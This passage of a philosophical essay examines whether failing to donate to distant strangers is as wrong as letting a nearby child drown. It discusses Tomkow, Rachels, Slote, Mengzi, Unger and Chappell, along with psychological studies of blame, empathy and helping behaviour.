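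Caplan's other example is the Good Samaritan, who became a lasting symbol of going beyond duty. He bandaged a stranger, took him to an inn on his donkey and paid two days' wages for his care, with a promise of more. Caplan finds it implausible that everyone on earth is obliged to be far more generous than that. But in Luke's gospel, Jesus tells the story to a lawyer who has asked whom he must love as his neighbour, and ends by telling him to do the same, which suggests that such help is a duty. Caplan's quotation also leaves out the priest and the Levite, who see the wounded man and pass by on the other side.

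His argument about numbers is stronger. He imagines drowning children as far as the eye can see, at every hour of the day, and says that this is the world we live in. Zwolinski largely agrees, because a commitment to saving every starving child would consume a person's life. Like Epstein's worry about the law, this argument may limit how much she has to give. But it doesn't show that she is allowed to give nothing, and it has nothing to do with her character.

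### The man who stayed at home

Tomkow's second step is about luck. The man at the pond was unlucky enough to meet a drowning child, while his equally callous neighbour was still in bed. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel calls this luck in one's circumstances, meaning the moral tests a person happens to face. Ordinary Germans under the Nazis had the chance to oppose the regime, and he thinks most of them are culpable for failing to do so. People in other countries who would have behaved just as badly never faced that test, so he thinks they are not culpable in the same way. Nagel writes, "We judge people for what they actually do or fail to do".

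Nagel finds this paradoxical, because it seems irrational to blame someone for something that depended on where he happened to live. But even if the German and the foreigner have equally bad characters, the German may have informed on his neighbours while the foreigner did not. Likewise, Tomkow may be right that the man at the pond is no worse a person than the man in bed, but it doesn't follow that the man at the pond did nothing wrong.

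The same reasoning would imply that a murderer did nothing wrong. Suppose a husband drowns his wife for the insurance money. He would have been just as bad a person if he had never married, since he would have been just as willing to kill a wife for money, but it was still wrong to drown her.

Tomkow can answer that the wife had a right not to be killed, whereas the child has no right to be rescued. But he set out to show that the child has no such right, and the example of the man who stayed at home doesn't support that claim. His argument is stronger if he offers it only as an explanation of our horror. He would then be saying that we would feel the same about the man at the pond even if the man had no duty to rescue the child, so our horror isn't evidence that he had one.

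We can test this explanation by keeping character the same and changing what each person can do. Two brothers see the child in the water and shrug, one from the bank and the other from behind a high locked fence. They are equally callous, and anyone who saw them shrug would know it. But the child's parents would ask only the brother on the bank why he didn't go in. If both men reformed ten years later, they would both be ashamed of how little they had cared. The one on the bank would also have the child's death to answer for. Tomkow could say that the parents and the man on the bank are confused, but he can't explain their reactions by that man's bad character, because his brother's is just as bad.

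Some philosophers think that luck can never affect how much blame a person deserves. They may say that the man in bed is as blameworthy as the man at the pond, since he would freely have done the same thing. Even they don't have to accept Tomkow's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes Michael Zimmerman's distinction between how blameworthy people are and how many things they are to blame for. On this distinction, the two men can be equally blameworthy even though only the man at the pond is to blame for leaving a child to drown.

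Someone may still deny that there is a duty to rescue the child, but she has to argue for that directly. How bad the man who lets the child drown is makes no difference to whether the duty exists.

### Two cousins and a bath

If a person's character can distort our view of what he did, we could compare two people with the same character. The best-known pair comes from Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same plan and the same reason, but as he enters the bathroom, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is delighted and watches him drown, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary.

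Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that it would be grotesque for Jones to plead that he had only let the boy die. Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If Rachels is right, this is a problem for Tomkow's view, because Smith certainly did wrong, so Jones must have done wrong too.

But the greed and the planned murder may be so shocking that we can't notice any smaller difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* credits this objection to Richard Trammell, who made it in 1975. Rachels's own argument makes the objection more plausible, because he treats the cousins alike on the grounds that they had the same motive and aim, and that we would infer that each is a bad man. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, points out that philosophers on Rachels's side often accuse their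 opponents of confusing acts with characters. The same accusation can be made against Rachels's side, since two men's identical characters may make us think that different acts are alike.

Nesbitt (1995), in *Is Killing No Worse than Letting Die?*, objected that Jones in such stories is fully prepared to kill. If Jones would happily watch his cousin drown but would never push him under, he seems less bad than Smith. Perrett (1996), in *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument*, replied that Nesbitt had misunderstood the argument, which requires two cases with no other relevant difference. Perrett has a point, because Nesbitt's new Jones differs from Smith in what he is willing to do as well as in what he does, and we may think better of him only because he is unwilling to kill.

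Hill adds a third case, in which Jones finds his cousin already drowning but insists on killing him instead of letting him drown. Hill thinks this is worse than watching him drown. A critic may say that only Jones's preference for doing it with his own hands is worse. Hill replies that this preference could be worse only if killing is worse. That doesn't seem right. A man who insists on telling his rival in person that she has lost her job, so that he can watch her face, is nastier than one who leaves it to the personnel department, even though telling her himself is no worse than letting them tell her.

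Warren Quinn's explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports it, allows both sides to be partly right. Killing someone is harder to justify than letting him die, but the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. Quinn's analogy is that the police can justify entering your home more easily than your neighbour can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as an unjustified one by a neighbour. So you might be allowed to leave one child in the water to save five others, but not to drown one child to save five, and Smith and Jones could still be equally bad.

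Singer needs only the claim that it is wrong to let someone die when saving them would require little sacrifice. This is much weaker than the claim that letting die is as wrong as killing. In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), Rachels quotes Philippa Foot as an opponent. Foot thought it nonsense to put letting people starve on a level with sending them poisoned food, but she also thought there was "surely something wrong with us" for letting them starve.

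Hill has a modern version of her contrast. In one case, you spend $3,400 over four years on things like video games, fancy beer, dental work and books for your children, when you could have used the money to save a child's life. In the other, you get the same things for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill thinks that only spending the money is permissible. Nearly everyone will agree that pressing the buttons is far worse, but that doesn't show that spending the money is permissible. The list also makes the spending look more innocent than it otherwise might, because it mixes luxuries like fancy beer with needs like dental work.

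### Four people who walk on

Jones is a poor guide to ordinary failures to help, because he came to the bathroom to commit murder. Suppose instead that four people pass the pond on different days. Each time, a child is drowning in water shallow enough to wade through, and nobody else is there.

| Why the person walked on | What would probably have led to a rescue | What walking on shows |
|---|---|---|
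| Didn't notice the child | A shout from someone else | Very little, unless this person is often oblivious to others |
| Was afraid of the water | A rope to throw, or a companion | Timidity, but no lack of concern |
| Wanted to keep dry shoes | A pair of rubber boots | That a stranger's life counts for very little with this person |
| Wanted the child dead | Nothing | Malice |

The middle column is a good guide to character because it shows how small a change would have been enough for the person to help. A frightened woman who would have thrown a rope if she had one is close to being a rescuer. A man who would have gone in if he had been wearing boots is less malicious than the one who wanted the child dead, but he treated the child's life as worth no more than a pair of shoes.

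What these people should have done varies much less. The man with the shoes, the man who wanted the child dead and the frightened woman should all have gone in. If the woman couldn't make herself do it, she should at least have shouted for help. Only the person who didn't notice is in a different position, since he may have had no reason to look more carefully.

Letting a child drown can be evidence of a bad character, but that character need not be what makes it wrong. Without an employer's racism there would be no discrimination, whereas the child in the pond needs rescuing whether the man who sees it is callous or frightened.

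Some acts show bad character without being wrong. In *Exhibiting character flaws*, Pruss (2023) imagines Carl trapped beside a bomb. Alice would lose her sight if she went through a radioactive tunnel to defuse it, and Bob would lose both his sight and his mobility, so neither is obliged to go. Alice makes a moving speech to persuade Bob that heroism matters more than sight, and when he asks why she doesn't go herself, she says she isn't obliged to. Pruss thinks Alice does nothing wrong, since it would be good if Bob went, but that her speech shows a particularly bad character. One could object that she is manipulating Bob, but Pruss seems right if everything she tells him is true and she is open about her own refusal.

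Alice's case gives Tomkow a model for what he wants to say about the pond. But we can explain why she did nothing wrong, because the rescue would have blinded her, whereas the man at the pond would have lost only a pair of shoes. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, describes a bystander who idly watches a child drown as vicious because he is indifferent to human life, and blameworthy because his actions reflect that indifference. Clancy also separates blame from wrongness, allowing that a person might be blameworthy for a right act. His account therefore explains what is bad about the bystander but leaves open whether he had a duty, and Tomkow could accept most of it.

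### How people judge acts and persons

Psychologists have found that most people can also distinguish how wrong an act is from what it reveals about character. In a 2011 paper, David Tannenbaum, Eric Uhlmann and Daniel Diermeier asked people to compare two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. People thought beating the woman was the worse act but beating the cat revealed more about the man's bad character. If people judged acts only by what they reveal about character, they would have ranked the two the same way both times. In another study in the paper, people preferred to hire a more expensive chief executive over a cheaper one who had asked for a frivolous perk, which cost little but seemed to show what he was like.

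In a related study, people thought worse of a manager who mistreated only his black employees than of one who mistreated everybody, although the second manager had more victims. In a project published in 2016, 25 research groups repeated this and nine other studies of moral judgment by Uhlmann and his collaborators, all unpublished at the time. The finding about the managers held up well, but four of the ten studies failed at least one of the project's tests for replication. The finding shows that people don't judge character by counting victims. It is weaker evidence about how people judge acts, because racial mistreatment may also be a worse thing to do to each victim.

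Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared several kinds of judgment about the same acts. His stories separately varied whether a person wanted to cause harm, whether she believed she would, and whether the harm happened. In one, a woman in a sculpture class is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and she may burn his hand. When people judged how wrong or permissible her act was, they relied mainly on what she wanted and believed. When they judged how much she was to blame and how severely to punish her, they also gave weight to whether she had burned him. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, a recent review, still describe judgments of wrongness this way.

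Cushman also found that when a man tries to poison a rival and fails, people punish him less if the rival happens to die that day from an unrelated cause than if the rival lives. It is as if the real cause of death had taken some of the blame. Critics suggested that people had misunderstood what they were asked to punish him for, but Cushman and his colleagues later reported evidence against this.

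Cushman's finding about wrongness suggests that ordinary people do judge acts by what is in the agent's mind, but it does little to support a defense of the non-donor based on her character. Cushman varied whether the agent wanted to hurt someone and whether the agent expected to. Neither the man with the shoes nor the non-donor wants anyone to die, and Cushman didn't ask whether an act is less wrong when the person is generally kind to her friends.

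His stories were also about people who acted, and people usually judge failures to act more gently. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated a well-known 1991 experiment, using 313 participants. A tennis player is having dinner with a rival the night before a match and wants him to be ill. He knows that the salad dressing contains something the rival is allergic to. Some participants read that he recommended the dressing, and others that the rival chose it and he kept quiet. The first group thought his behaviour more immoral, a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation.

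This case is much like that of Rachels's cousins, but with an upset stomach instead of a death. The player has the same malicious motive in both versions, yet people still saw a difference between acting and keeping quiet. So malice doesn't always keep people from seeing that difference, though it may when the victim is a child and the motive is an inheritance. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge omissions less harshly mainly because they see the person as less of a cause of the harm, and that they make the same distinction when judging causes in nonmoral cases. That may explain why people think failing to save someone is less bad than killing them, but it gives us no reason to think they consider the failure permissible.

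Nagel's claims about luck have fared less well, at least where luck affects only the result. He thought we blame a reckless driver much more if a pedestrian happens to be in his path. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, showed people a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, and the great majority said the two had acted equally wrongly and were equally to blame. When different people judged each agent, the result did affect their judgments, apparently because those who heard about a bad result thought the risk had been greater. This doesn't help Tomkow, because the two drivers drove in exactly the same way, whereas the man in bed never walked past anyone.

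### Students in a hurry

We should be careful about judging even the man at the pond from one failure to help. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, most of whom were presumably more concerned than average with helping others. Each student had to walk to another building and give a short talk. Half were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates, and half about the Good Samaritan. The researchers told some that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man working for the researchers, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

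Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help. Among those with time to spare, 63 per cent did, compared with 45 per cent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 per cent of those who were late. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. The students' answers to questions about why they were religious didn't predict who would help.

This experiment was small, with only ten students in the greatest hurry. Of the students whose topic was the parable, 53 per cent helped, against 29 per cent of the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but Darley and Batson went too far in suggesting that thinking about the parable had no effect. In 1975 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data and argued that they gave some evidence that it did.

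The students who hurried past may not have been callous. Some seemed anxious when they arrived, and they had promised to help a researcher who was waiting for them. Batson and other colleagues tested this explanation in 1978 with 40 students at the University of Kansas, varying how late the students were and how much the research depended on them. Few students stopped if they were late for something important, but being late made much less difference if they thought their presence hardly mattered. This suggests that many hurried students were torn between two people who needed them and chose badly.

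How much a failure to help shows about a person depends on how often decent people fail in the same way. Suppose that 10 people in every 100 are callous and never help strangers. If the other 90 are in as much of a hurry as the most rushed seminary students, about 81 of them will also walk past. Only 10 of the 91 who walk past, or about 11 per cent, are then callous, so we learn almost nothing about a person from seeing them walk past. At the pond, where there is no hurry and the child is plainly drowning, perhaps only two of the 90 would walk past. Ten of the 12 people who walked past would then be callous, or 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, except for the rate among the rushed students, but they illustrate why it is reasonable to think very badly of the man with the shoes and much less reasonable to think badly of a student in a hurry.

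We also learn little about a person from the fact that she doesn't give. If nine out of ten kind people don't give either, the chance that she is callous is again only 11 per cent. She is right to resent anyone who calls her callous on that evidence. But the calculation can't show that she does nothing wrong, because a sick man needs a doctor just as much however many people step over him.

In 1979, Rachels imagined a man who can't be bothered to hand a spare sandwich to a child starving in the same room. Rachels called him a moral monster, and could find no important difference between what he does and what most people in rich countries do. Yet he thought decent people could "act monstrously" without being monsters, because almost everyone around them gives little and it takes unusual effort to realise what follows from giving so little. He thought a person who has worked this out and still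 does nothing is more to blame than before.

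## Does weaker empathy for distant people make it permissible not to give?

The child in the pond upsets people far more than a charity's leaflet does. Michael Slote thinks this difference in feeling matters morally. In his earlier book, which bases right and wrong on motives, he judged acts by the agent's own benevolence or indifference. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Slote (2007) judges them by comparison with a person whose empathy is fully developed, and he uses this standard to answer Singer directly.

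### Slote's answer to Singer

Slote uses "empathy" to mean feeling another person's pain, as opposed to feeling sorry for someone in pain. He accepts the view of many psychologists that real concern for others develops from empathy.

His moral premise is that an act is wrong if and only if it expresses a lack of "fully developed empathic concern" for others. His psychological premise is that even fully developed human empathy responds more strongly to a need we perceive than to one we know only by description. For this he relies on Hume and on Martin Hoffman, a psychologist who studied how children become moral. Together, the premises imply that turning away from the child shows a lack of concern that ignoring a charity's appeal need not show, and so that we have a stronger obligation to the child in front of us.

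This version avoids some of the problems with Slote's earlier criterion. A man who feels nothing for the drowning child still has a duty to save the child, and he can fulfil it, because wading in doesn't express his lack of feeling. The father who hurries past the pond to his daughter's concert also does wrong. Slote gives almost the same example, in which a man lets a child he doesn't know drown because his daughter would be disappointed if he were out when she got home from school.

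Slote doesn't think distance itself matters. The philosopher Frances Kamm does, and she imagines a woman with such good eyesight that she can see someone suffering overseas. Kamm thinks the woman may switch off her long-distance vision and give that person no more attention than anyone else far away. Slote replies that it would be inhumane for the woman to look at someone in danger, turn away, and instead help someone she had only heard about.

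Television likewise lets most of us see distant suffering. If seeing a need strengthens the duty to meet it, a woman who watches a report on a famine owes its victims more than her neighbour who changed the channel does. She could then reduce her duties by avoiding the news. Slote could answer that avoiding the news for that reason would itself show a lack of concern. That seems right, but the people she would be failing to care about are people whose need she knows only by description, so they must already have a serious claim on her.

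### How much does weaker empathy excuse?

Even if both premises are true, they show only that distant people have a weaker claim on us. Scanlon's driver has only heard on the radio that a patient needs the medicine, but he still has to stop. A distant person's claim can be much weaker than a drowning child's and still far outweigh our reason to buy a new coat.

*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) reprints a short argument by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer that makes this point. Trachoma is an infection that slowly blinds children in poor countries, and a $25 donation can prevent one case. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. So a parent who refuses to give the $25 is treating another child's sight as worth less than a thousandth as much. On this argument, parents may favour their own children enormously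 but should still give the $25.

Slote thinks that people with fully developed concern would generally give something to relieve suffering in poor countries, and that someone who refuses to give anything therefore acts wrongly. Hume doubted that anyone feels a love of mankind as such, but Slote suspects that he did so because people in the eighteenth century could learn little about distant countries and do little for them. According to Hoffman, by adolescence children can empathise with whole groups of suffering people. Slote thinks parents and schools could strengthen this ability with films, novels and student exchanges.

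So the non-donor acts wrongly on Slote's view too. But a person who has recently done a lot for others may ignore an appeal without showing a lack of concern, and she may give far less than Singer's strong principle demands. Slote is deliberately vague about how much she must give. He suspects that it is more than most of us give now but much less than most of what we own, and says we can't know more until we have tried harder to educate people's empathy. That answer may be honest, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to give now.

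He can at least explain why we admire people who give up every comfort for strangers but don't think everyone must do the same. Someone can be a fully competent driver and still drive less well than a stunt driver. Similarly, a few people have a gift for empathy that exceeds even fully developed empathy in the rest of us, and they do more than their duty.

In *A symposium on Michael Slote’s The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (Slote, Noddings and colleagues 2010), Nel Noddings, one of the first philosophers to develop an ethics of care, gives a different reason for limiting the duty. She looks at the pile of appeals on her desk and concludes that she can't respond to all of them again. If she helps one more person, she must neglect the next in line. Her argument, like Caplan's about numbers, may limit how much she has to give, but it doesn't excuse someone who hasn't helped anyone yet.

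Singer and Slote debated this in a recorded conversation for Philosophy TV, posted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy. According to a blogger's report, *Informative and entertaining debate between Singer and Slote* (2010), Slote argued that we may *blame* people who leave the child more than people who don't donate, because leaving the child shows a greater lack of empathy. Singer could accept that and still hold that both act wrongly. The blogger agreed with Slote that we must consider motives when we judge actions, but found Singer's objections to reducing everything to empathy "devastating".

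### Mengzi's child and the king's ox

The Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who lived in the fourth century BCE, imagined someone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. He held that anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted the parents' favour or a good name among their neighbours, or because they disliked the sound of the child's cries. Schwitzgebel points out that Mengzi didn't claim everyone would then save the child. Mengzi called the feeling a "sprout" of benevolence, which a person still has to cultivate.

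In another story, King Xuan of Qi saw some men leading an ox past his hall to kill it and consecrate a bell with its blood. The king couldn't bear its frightened look, which reminded him of an innocent man going to his execution, so he told them to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being cheap, but Mengzi explained that the king had seen the ox and not the sheep.

That is the difference Slote thinks matters, and Mengzi didn't criticise the king for it. Mengzi even advised gentlemen to stay away from the kitchen so that the suffering of the animals killed there wouldn't affect them too much. Confucians also hold that we should care most about our families and less about people further away.

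But Mengzi told the story because the king had asked whether someone like him could care for his people. The question was reasonable, because when the king invaded the neighbouring state of Yan, its people welcomed his army with food and soup, and he had them bound and killed. Mengzi answered that a king who could pity an ox could certainly care for his people. Denying this would be like claiming he could see the tip of a hair but not a cartload of firewood. Mengzi thought the king needed to *extend* his kindness from the ox to his people.

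Slote would also say that the king fell short, since his empathy was far from fully developed. Slote and Mengzi agree that we may care more about those close to us. But Mengzi would not accept weak feelings for distant people as a reason to do nothing for them, because that was the king's excuse. Schwitzgebel thinks Singer's argument has the same core as Mengzi's, since Singer starts from our concern for a nearby child and asks us to extend it to children who are like that child in every way that matters.

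Scholars disagree about whether Mengzi wanted the king to extend a feeling or to treat similar cases alike. Consistency alone wouldn't require the king to care more about distant people because, as the translator Bryan Van Norden has noted, a person can also become consistent by caring less about those nearby. The king could have been consistent by killing the ox. Mengzi therefore has to assume the king was right to pity the ox, just as Singer has to assume we are right to save the child.

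The Philosophers' Magazine's *the beginnings of morality* suggests how empathy might spread. Mengzi revived the king's pity by getting him to remember the trembling ox, while reminding him of his duty to his subjects. Similarly, Hoffman found that the most effective way for parents to teach children not to hurt others is to draw their attention to how the victim feels. Slote (2020), in *Between Psychology and Philosophy*, is more pessimistic about adults, and calls both Chinese and Western ideas about cultivating one's own virtue psychologically unrealistic. But the king could stop killing people before he felt anything for them, and a non-donor can set up a monthly payment before feeling anything for the people it helps.

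There is slight evidence that appeals like Mengzi's increase donations. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues showed each online participant one of ninety arguments for giving to charity, then let them donate part of a possible $10 bonus. Participants donated an average of $3.86 after reading one of the six arguments that extended concern from people nearby to people far away, compared with $3.38 after reading one of the others. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

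### Could fully developed empathy be biased?

If people naturally feel more for members of their own race, Slote's theory seems to allow them to favour their own race. Slote calls this a very serious objection. He replies that Hoffman found "surprisingly little evidence" of such a bias, apart from at least one study of children. Children may learn the bias from their parents or society, and any inborn tendency might fade as they grow up. Slote admits that his theory might be "hostage to future biological and psychological research", but doesn't think this makes it less promising.

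He also suggested, citing the philosopher Jorge Garcia, that a mild preference for one's own race may be acceptable if it involves no hatred of other races or indifference to them. This is hard to believe in the case of rescues, because a lifeguard who always swam first to the child of his own race would be acting wrongly, even if he always went back for the other child.

Chappell (2019), in *Overriding Virtue*, argues that the objection doesn't depend on what psychologists find. If fully developed human empathy *had* turned out to be racially biased, racism would still have been wrong, so something other than empathy would have made it wrong. That same thing could presumably make racism wrong in the actual world too, so it isn't clear why we need a theory based on empathy. Chappell adds that Slote has told him that he no longer thinks his own theory depends on the facts in this way.

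Slote could say that racially biased empathy wouldn't count as fully developed, but then he needs to explain what does count. In the 2010 symposium, John Cottingham asked why fully developed empathy should have any authority over a man who doesn't feel it. One could answer that Christ commanded us to love each other, that caring societies are happier, or that the man's daughter deserves his care. But each answer bases morality on something other than empathy.

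Slote (2010), in *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier*, answered that he doesn't have to claim that anyone *ought* to feel empathy. He thinks empathy is part of what moral words mean. A psychopath can't fully understand "wrong", just as a blind person can't fully understand "red", but a psychopath's acts can still be wrong. This may explain how people without empathy can have duties, but it doesn't explain why the standard should include a preference for people we can see but not for people of our own race.

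Julia Driver, another contributor, argued that we often have to correct our feelings by reflecting on them. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first has to dampen her empathy, or it would overwhelm her. Slote replied that misguided empathy should be corrected with more empathy, so a man who cares only about his family needs to learn to feel for strangers. Annette Baier objected that societies can manipulate what people feel. Slote answered that fully developed empathy may be a fixed standard, no matter how far particular societies fall short of it.

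But if more empathy would correct a preference for one's own race, it might also correct a preference for people one can see. Slote expects that even the best education would leave us preferring those close to us, and he sees nothing wrong with that. Hoffman also thinks no training could remove this preference, but he calls it a bias and thinks morality has to be impartial. Bertrand Russell, whom Chappell quotes, thought sympathy could develop until statistics were enough to move a person, though he said this was rare. Gregory Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, defends empathy as a virtue but accepts that it sometimes makes people partial and unfair.

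Singer and Slote disagree about whether feeling more for the people we see is part of mature empathy or a bias we haven't outgrown. This is a moral question, so psychologists can't settle it by showing what well-brought-up people usually feel. In relying on the psychological premise, Slote therefore already assumes part of what he needs to prove.

Slote came to doubt one of the judgments he had based on whether people see their victims. In 2007 he thought that the American soldiers who shot villagers at My Lai in Vietnam did something worse than airmen who killed civilians they never saw, probably because the soldiers showed a greater lack of empathy. Cottingham objected that modern weapons give us good reason to distrust this reaction. Slote replied that the philosopher Rita Manning had convinced him the issues were more complicated, and he no longer knew what to say about them.

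### The trapped miners

Charles Fried argued in a 1970 book that we should let trapped miners die if the money needed to rescue them could instead buy safety devices that would save more lives in later years. He also argued that we should be willing to tell the miners this face to face if we could.

Slote thinks that anyone who chose this would lack compassion and act less well than someone who chose the rescue. The person choosing may be far away and know about the miners only from reports, so Slote can't appeal to what she sees. He argues that empathy also responds more strongly to present danger than to future danger.

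Lives are at stake on both sides of this choice, whereas the non-donor is choosing between lives and a coat. Believing that the trapped miners should come first therefore gives no reason to put a coat before either group. The case is more relevant to a donor choosing between an earthquake appeal and a programme that prevents future deaths.

Chappell thinks we should buy the devices, and supports this by imagining people who have to choose without knowing who they are. Suppose ten miners are trapped and the devices would save thirty others later. You know you are one of the forty, but not which one. The rescue gives you a 1 in 4 chance of living, and the devices give you a 3 in 4 chance. If you cared only about yourself, you would choose the devices. Chappell concludes that our sympathy for the trapped miners misleads us, and that it would be self-indulgent to put our feelings above people's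 lives.

Slote could object that this thought experiment leaves out how the person choosing is related to people who are in danger now, so it can't show that this relationship, which he thinks is important, is irrelevant. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't explain why the thirty should die because someone felt more strongly about the ten. A better argument for the rescue would appeal to the risk each miner faces. Each trapped miner will almost certainly die without help, whereas if the thirty later deaths will occur among 10,000 miners, each of them faces a risk of only 3 in 1,000. Some people think we should first help those in the greatest danger. They may be wrong, but their reason doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

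Slote accepts that saving enough distant people can matter more than saving the trapped miners. If the devices would save ten times as many people, he says, a compassionate person might let the trapped miners die, "with wrenching sadness". Cottingham thought this conceded the argument, because Slote was now relying on arithmetic rather than empathy. Slote replied that most people who think it wrong to kill one person to save five also think it could be right to kill one to save a much larger number, and this doesn't mean that they care only about consequences. He is right about that, because one can give some weight to a present danger without giving it unlimited weight.

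It is harder to tell whether empathy explains the change of mind. Slote says that very large numbers can engage our empathy strongly enough to change our judgment, but empathy often responds to things that have little to do with how many people need help. Prospect's *Against Empathy*, a review of a book by the psychologist Paul Bloom, describes an experiment in which people drew a number that identified who would receive their donation. Those who drew the number before deciding how much to give donated 60 per cent more than those who drew it afterwards, although the number had nothing to do with how much the recipient needed the money.

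A person who lets ten miners die to save a hundred has probably counted them, and is unlikely to feel ten times as much for the hundred. Slote could say that fully developed empathy does grow in proportion to the number of people. But such empathy would be much closer to the sympathy Russell described, and a person who had it would also be moved by a charity's estimate of how many deaths her money could prevent.

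## Can not giving be as wrong as letting the child drown, yet less blameworthy?

Slote argued that because distant suffering moves us less, it is sometimes permissible to ignore it. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell start from the same fact but draw a conclusion only about blame. On their view, we can accept that we should prevent deaths from poverty instead of buying luxuries, and still deny that people who don't are as bad as someone who watches a child drown. A reader who thinks that accepting the duty means judging those people so harshly will probably reject both the duty and the judgment, since hardly anyone believes that most of her friends are that bad.

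To keep the first claim and drop the second, they have to explain how one person can deserve far more blame than another when both failed to make the same small sacrifice to save a life, and perhaps acted equally wrongly.

### How much a refusal reveals

Their explanation combines a theory of blame with a claim about psychology. The theory, which they take from P. F. Strawson and Nomy Arpaly, is that people are blameworthy to the extent that their acts show too little good will towards others. A person has enough good will if her desire for others to do well is strong enough, both in absolute terms and compared with what she wants for herself.

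The psychological claim is that how much a person cares differs from how much of that care she feels at a given moment. Nobody can constantly feel everything she cares about. A man who loves his brother may not think of him all week, until he finds an old photograph and calls him. What we feel depends partly on salience, the power of something to draw our attention without effort on our part. In a black-and-white picture of a fruit bowl with one yellow banana, most people can't help looking at the banana.

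Few things are as salient as a child drowning in front of you. Seeing the child fully activates whatever concern a passer-by has for strangers, so if he still walks on, he can't have much. A woman who throws away a charity's leaflet may still care a great deal about strangers, because the leaflet activates so little of her concern.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a person helps whenever the value she puts on a stranger's life, multiplied by the fraction of her concern that is active, exceeds the cost to her. At the pond all of a person's concern is active, so a man who won't ruin £200 worth of clothes values the child's life at £200 or less. Now suppose that a £200 donation would certainly save a life, but the leaflet activates only a fiftieth of the woman's concern. She could value the stranger's life at up to £10,000 and still not give.

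That figure is only an upper limit. If she throws the leaflet away because strangers mean nothing to her, she is as callous as the man at the pond, and the victims' distance does nothing to excuse her. The excuse applies only to people who would have gone into the pond to save the child, though that is probably most people.

None of this affects whether she ought to have given. In *Singer's Pond and Quality of Will*, Chappell wrote that how vivid a need seems to us can't plausibly change how much reason we have to meet it. Slote had assumed that if vividness matters, Singer must be wrong about what we ought to do, but that doesn't follow if vividness affects only how blameworthy we are.

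### The sedan and the envelope

The philosopher Peter Unger had already argued that salience, which he called conspicuousness, explains much of our reaction to such cases. In one case from his book *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), you are driving a vintage sedan you have lovingly restored. At a lonely crossroads, a man with a badly cut leg asks you to take him to hospital. He will lose the leg if you refuse, but his blood would do more than $5,000 of damage to your upholstery. You drive on. In another case, UNICEF sends you a letter asking for $100. You throw it away, knowing that over thirty more children will soon die if you don't send the money.

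Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person with the envelope, even though helping would have cost the driver fifty times as much and saved only a leg. Unger thought the main difference was that you can't help noticing the wounded man's need, whereas the children's need is easy to ignore.

To separate conspicuousness from distance, Unger imagined that you arrive at a holiday bungalow and find an appeal from a local charity for sick and dying children, some of them next door. He expected people not to condemn you for ignoring it, even though the children are close. The philosopher Fiona Woollard disagreed. She thought it was not all right to sip a margarita by the pool and do nothing, knowing that orphans are starving next door. Unger and Woollard may be picturing different scenes. The nearby children are inconspicuous if you read the appeal and forget it, but not if you are lying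 by the pool thinking about them.

Unger also thought that donating feels futile because the problem is so large, while driving one man to hospital seems to put everything right. But there are wounded people at other crossroads too, and the driver can't see them. For Unger, none of these differences matters morally. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell can agree with him about what the two people should have done and still think much worse of the driver.

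### Electric shocks, a thief and a hungry girl

Chappell and Yetter-Chappell support their psychological claim with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant to give another man, the "learner", stronger and stronger electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks weren't real. Milgram varied how close the learner was to the participant, and used 40 participants in each version.

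| Where the learner was | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In the next room, not crying out | 26 |
| In the next room, crying out | 25 |
| In the same room | 16 |
| Beside the participant, who had to hold his hand on the shock plate | 12 |

These groups were small, but *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that the learner's proximity was one of eight factors that affected how many people continued.

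The results fit the salience explanation only roughly. Screams are hard to ignore, yet hearing them through the wall made almost no difference. Holding a man's hand on a plate is a different act from pressing a switch, and participants may have refused for that reason. They were also hurting someone rather than failing to help.

The experimenter was salient too. When he left the room and told participants to carry on without him, only 9 of 40 continued to the end, compared with 25 when he stayed. So even when someone ignores a very salient need, we can't conclude that he hardly cares until we know what other pressures he was under. The pond case avoids this problem because the only competing concern is a pair of shoes.

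In 2013, the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested whether distance itself affects how strongly people think someone is obliged to help. They were responding to two cases from Frances Kamm. In both, you are visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning, and you alone can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. In the first case you see the children, and in the second you know they are drowning in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks your obligation is stronger in the first case because the children are nearer.

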